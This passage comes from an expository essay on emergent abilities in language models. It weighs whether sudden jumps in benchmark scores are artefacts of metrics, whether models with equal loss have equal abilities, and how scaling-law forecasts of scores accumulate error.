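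Their simplest case is an answer several tokens long, such as a sum. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with size, so that the probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly. If a task gives credit only when all k tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^k, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx k(1-p)$$

Let p go from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 on answers of five tokens. Accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability taking off. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. (Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published curves quite well.)

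Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, improvement was smooth. Small test sets also made the improvement look more sudden than it was. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred sums. When they generated more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

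They then looked at emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scores, exact match with the target answer and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. They could also make an image-compressing network seem to gain an ability suddenly. Its reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but the ability seemed to emerge when they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

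The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes parts of this case. It lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, that still show discontinuities under other metrics. It also questions the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the range of a family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100, though most people would call the last step a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, not that language models can't have them.

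### How far continuous metrics answer it

MMLU answers are a single letter, so there is no p^k to worry about, but accuracy could still hide gradual progress. Du and colleagues therefore rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, averaged over the questions. On a single question it is

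$$B = (1 - q_{\text{right}})^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong options}} q^2$$

where q is the probability that the model gives to an option. Lower is better. Both metrics began to show real improvement at about the same loss as accuracy did.

The Brier score was already falling before the threshold, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. Du and colleagues reply with an example. Suppose the right answer is equally often A, B, C or D. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. This is half the first model's score, though neither model's answers depend on the question. Only a score below 0.75 demonstrates some knowledge of the answers, and the checkpoints didn't score that low until they reached the threshold.

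They apply the same reasoning to four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that Google's LaMDA models improved smoothly by Brier score. Assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, random guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these baselines. The division is a guess, but it agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for two options, which also gives 0.25 when both options are equally likely.

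Du and colleagues' argument against Xia and colleagues is less convincing. They rightly object that the perplexity of the correct option is a poor measure, since the perplexity of the wrong options falls too, as Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA. But Xia and colleagues also reported that accuracy itself grew smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, which the objection doesn't address. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues' curves also climb gradually once they rise above chance.

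For MMLU and C-Eval, the reply does answer the strong form of the objection. The probability of the correct option has no built-in cutoff, yet it stayed flat and then rose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, as this one does. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports similar evidence from a different kind of experiment. Models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even on a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

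Du and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than the one Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, which was that abilities emerge both sharply and unpredictably. The curves in Du and colleagues' study aren't especially sharp, but someone who had only the checkpoints with losses above 2.2 couldn't have predicted the improvement from their MMLU scores on any of the three metrics.

A continuous metric also can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect the answer it scores. For example, Lieberum and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did better when they scored the text of its answers instead of the letters. If Du and colleagues took their probabilities from the letters, as their example with A, B, C and D suggests, their models may have learned something at losses above the threshold without affecting any of the three metrics.

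The two word-problem benchmarks, GSM8K and its Chinese version, are still open to the original objection. Du and colleagues scored both only by exact match, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Such a solution depends on many correct steps, so accuracy could stay near zero while each step steadily became more reliable. The benchmarks have only 1,319 English and 1,212 Chinese problems, so a success rate of one in several thousand would also usually be measured as zero. Half of the evidence for a common threshold at 2.2 therefore comes from the kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues had warned about.

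## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Du and colleagues' common curves cover models that differ in size and training length, but they give little evidence about other ways of reaching the same loss. Later studies varied the data, architecture and training settings. The assumption that equal loss means equal abilities has held up fairly well for models trained on the same data, with exceptions, including some on the benchmarks where Du and colleagues found thresholds.

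### Runs that share a curve

The best recent evidence for the assumption comes from research on how to train models when fresh text runs out. Developers can repeat the same text or have another model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested both methods on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The models were trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from one corpus, Dolma-3, and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens.

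When Qin and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss on held-out documents, all the runs fell on a single curve for each of five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and RACE. The paraphrased runs were the more demanding test, because rewriting documents in styles such as questions, FAQs and tables might have improved accuracy on question-answering benchmarks more than it lowered the loss on ordinary documents. Those runs still fell on the curve, although Qin and colleagues judged this from the plots and gave no figure for the scatter.

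Their study can't test for thresholds. Models this small score near chance on GSM8K and similar benchmarks, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer there instead of accuracy. This loss also followed one curve, but it can fall long before a model starts choosing the right answer, as Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat the link between loss and ability as a working assumption. They credit it to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with equal loss had equal abilities even when their architectures, training settings or tokenizers differed, as long as they were trained on the same data. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained on nearly the same data, but models from different companies rarely are.

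### What an average can hide

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that average error over a set of tasks follows loss smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the relation as

$$y = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma x}$$

where y is the error rate, x is the validation loss and the other symbols are fitted constants. At high loss the last term almost vanishes, and the error stays near ε.

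This curve has no threshold, but it could easily appear to have one. Each equal drop in loss multiplies the improvement over ε by the same factor. If γ were 2 and the improvement were 1 point at a loss of 3.0, it would be 2.7 points at 2.5, 7.4 points at 2.0 and 20 points at 1.5. On a benchmark with a few points of noise, the curve would look flat at first and then rise.

An average across tasks can also improve smoothly when each task improves abruptly. Suppose that ten tasks each jump from 25% to 75% correct, the first at a loss of 3.0 nats, the second at 2.9 and so on down to 2.1. The average then rises by 5 points each time the loss falls by 0.1 nats. A smooth average is therefore compatible with the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, and it doesn't help predict performance on a particular task.

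Lourie and colleagues individually examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed improvement that fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

The 39% figure measures how easily one can extrapolate a curve, not whether models with equal loss score alike. Du and colleagues' MMLU curve would probably count as a breakthrough, and so as a failure, even though models of three sizes follow it. The noisy and trendless tasks are more relevant, but some of the noise may just come from small models guessing.

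The tests themselves cause some of the irregularity. On Commonsense QA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in a second set of models, which were tested on a version with more answer options. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in the second set only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. An appendix to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reports that the SIQA benchmark had incorrect answer keys in the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their runs, a problem that no measure of loss could have fixed.

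### Loss on which text?

When models are trained on different data, their ranking by loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. At equal loss on C4, both groups scored the same on HellaSwag, but at equal loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training corpus looked better.

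A likely reason is that the RedPajama models were trained on more code and so predicted code better, which did not help them complete everyday stories.

Retrieval is a more extreme case, as Wei and colleagues had warned. *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's retrieval model RETRO, reports a WikiText-103 perplexity of 22.96 for a baseline model without retrieval and 18.97 for RETRO with Wikipedia as its database. With a database of about 1.8 trillion tokens, perplexity dropped to 3.92. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues attribute part of this drop to overlap with WikiText-103 that their filtering had missed. On the 2022 plot, 3.92 would lie far to the right of Chinchilla's 7.16, but finding a passage in a database does not show that the network has learned any law or medicine.

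### Lower loss without better scores

Two studies from 2026 found mismatches between loss and ability even with the training data held fixed. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, the second of which corresponds to a perplexity about 10% higher than at 0.1. Yet the models trained with these higher settings did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

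Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay organises a model's internal representations so that they are easier to adapt. If so, the models trained with it may have been easier to fine-tune without having learned more beforehand. The plots by Wei and colleagues and by Du and colleagues show scores without fine-tuning, so this result is only indirect evidence against them. The result matters more for forecasting what finished products can do, since developers normally fine-tune a model before releasing it.

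Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two 3-billion-parameter models without fine-tuning them. (This Wei is Lai Wei of ByteDance, not the Jason Wei of the 2022 plot.) They trained both on the same 250 billion tokens, but gave one four times as many layers, each half as wide. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two had almost the same average score on 14 benchmarks.

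They also compared two placements of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. At the same learning rate, the standard placement gave a slightly lower loss than their own design, KEEL, but a lower average score.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Data, tokens, size, architecture | Weight decay | Loss of 2.706 beat 2.609 after fine-tuning |
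| Chen and Wei, shape | Data, tokens, size | Depth, width, learning rate | Lower-loss model scored 52.2, the other 52.3 |
| Chen and Wei, normalisation | Data, tokens, size, depth, learning rate | Placement of normalisation | Lower-loss model scored 49.5, the other 50.5 |

The average scores in the comparison of shapes hide differences between tasks. The wide model, which had the lower loss, scored about a point higher on both HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored lower on MMLU (51.5 to 52.9), C-Eval (57.8 to 61.4) and GSM8K (35.3 to 38.1), all of which had a threshold in Du and colleagues' study. Loss seems to have predicted performance better on tasks that resemble continuing a text. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because the wide model also scored higher on AGIEval, another collection of exam questions.

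Each result comes from a single training run, and the learning rate matters a lot. The deep model averaged 52.3 with a learning rate twice the wide model's, but only 49.4 at the wide model's rate. Chen and Wei also compared losses on the training data, though held-out text would have been a cleaner test.

Small gaps in average scores can easily be noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained eight models with 150 million parameters each. Two had losses of 3.870 and 3.884 but average accuracies of 43.3% and 41.2%. Nearly all of that accuracy gap comes from one of the five benchmarks, COPA, on which they scored 60% and 50%. Every COPA score in the study is a whole percentage, which suggests a test of 100 questions, so the two models' COPA scores may differ by ten questions. Across all eight models,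 the correlation between loss and accuracy is about −0.64.

### Why scores stay flat and then rise

None of this explains why a score should stay at chance while loss falls. The models may be changing in ways that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models on them, using a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option.

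As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions improved, then got worse, then improved again. On the hardest questions, it got worse before it improved. Below the emergence threshold, the two trends roughly offset each other, which kept the average flat. The overall score began to rise sharply around when performance on the easiest questions started improving again.

On some hard questions, a model that has learned a little does worse than one that guesses. One such question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. A model that has picked up the physics but overlooks "doesn't" will choose a wrong answer. On average, small models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, and one of the two options they gave the highest probability was the answer to the question without "doesn't".

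The sorting may exaggerate the contrast, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how well the models below the threshold did. In their example of an easy question, the correct option is A, and the average probability falls steadily from A to D. Such a question may be easy only because small models favour the first option. As a shared bias strengthens, models do better on questions where it happens to be right and worse on the rest. The trends are also plotted against compute, so the plots don't show whether they would cancel in the same way against loss.

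Chance in training also affects a model's abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions. They used 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the models split into two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% because they failed to give a valid answer letter, while those in the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about 25% with every seed.

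The training losses of the 80 small models had a smooth distribution with a single peak, but their losses on MMLU fell into clusters. This is probably the most direct counterexample to the assumption that models with equal loss have equal abilities. The models shared their size, data and settings and had similar training losses, yet some could take the exam and others couldn't. The clusters differed mostly in whether the models could handle the answer format. The failing models would have scored near 25% instead of 0% under Hendrycks and colleagues' method, which always picks the most likely of the four letters.

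The same researchers did 200 training runs at each model size in their addition experiment. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen the ability appear suddenly and missed the gradual rise in the odds of learning it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for what changes inside a model when such a run succeeds. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct next number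 usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Before the jump, the relevant attention heads (units that each compute one set of weights) spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network evidently needed little further change. However, they had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, which made a strong result more likely.

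They also built an artificial task in which each output bit depends on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply whenever the model found the right inputs for another output. When they added the correct pattern to the model's attention, it learned the task almost at once. If language models learn thousands of such patterns at different times, the total loss can fall smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. The average of ten tasks with sudden jumps looked smooth for the same reason.

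The Pythia results are for simple tasks, and the point at which an ability appeared was measured in training steps, not loss. Larger models may have learned the sequence earlier only because their loss fell faster. This explanation can't account for the differences between seeds of the same size if their losses fell at nearly the same rate.

### Forecasting in two steps

A forecaster who accepts the assumption can predict a score before training the model. The first step is to estimate the loss from a scaling law fitted to smaller models, usually

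$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the rest are fitted constants. The second is to read the score off a curve of score against loss. An error in the first step carries over into the second:

$$\text{error in score} \approx \text{slope of the curve} \times \text{error in loss}$$

Results from Qin and colleagues indicate the rough size of the first error. They fitted an extended version of this law to models of up to 60 million parameters, and their predictions of larger models' losses were typically off by about 5%, or 0.11 nats at a loss of 2.2. On the steep last part of the Gopher curve, which rises by 107 points per nat, an error of that size would change the predicted MMLU score by about 12 points. Near a threshold, it could change whether the forecast includes the ability at all.

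Better tuning of the small models reduces this error. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. A law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. Even so, they warn that extrapolating loss compounds small errors, and recommend using small models mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows.

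The second step is harder when every available model is still on the flat part of the curve. Wu and Lo tried to get around this by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold. They extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. The forecast captured the rise on MMLU fairly well. But they located the threshold from where accuracy rose, so their data ran right up to that point. A forecaster whose largest model was well short of it would have had much less evidence to work from.

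Near a threshold, variation between seeds also makes an average forecast misleading. If a fraction q of training runs acquires an ability, the expected score is

$$q \times \text{score if learned} + (1-q) \times \text{score if not}$$

Suppose that 30% of runs would score 60% and the rest would score 25%. The expected score is 35.5%, which no run would get. A developer who can afford only one large run would learn more from the probability of getting the higher score than from the expected score, but estimating that probability takes many runs at a comparable scale.
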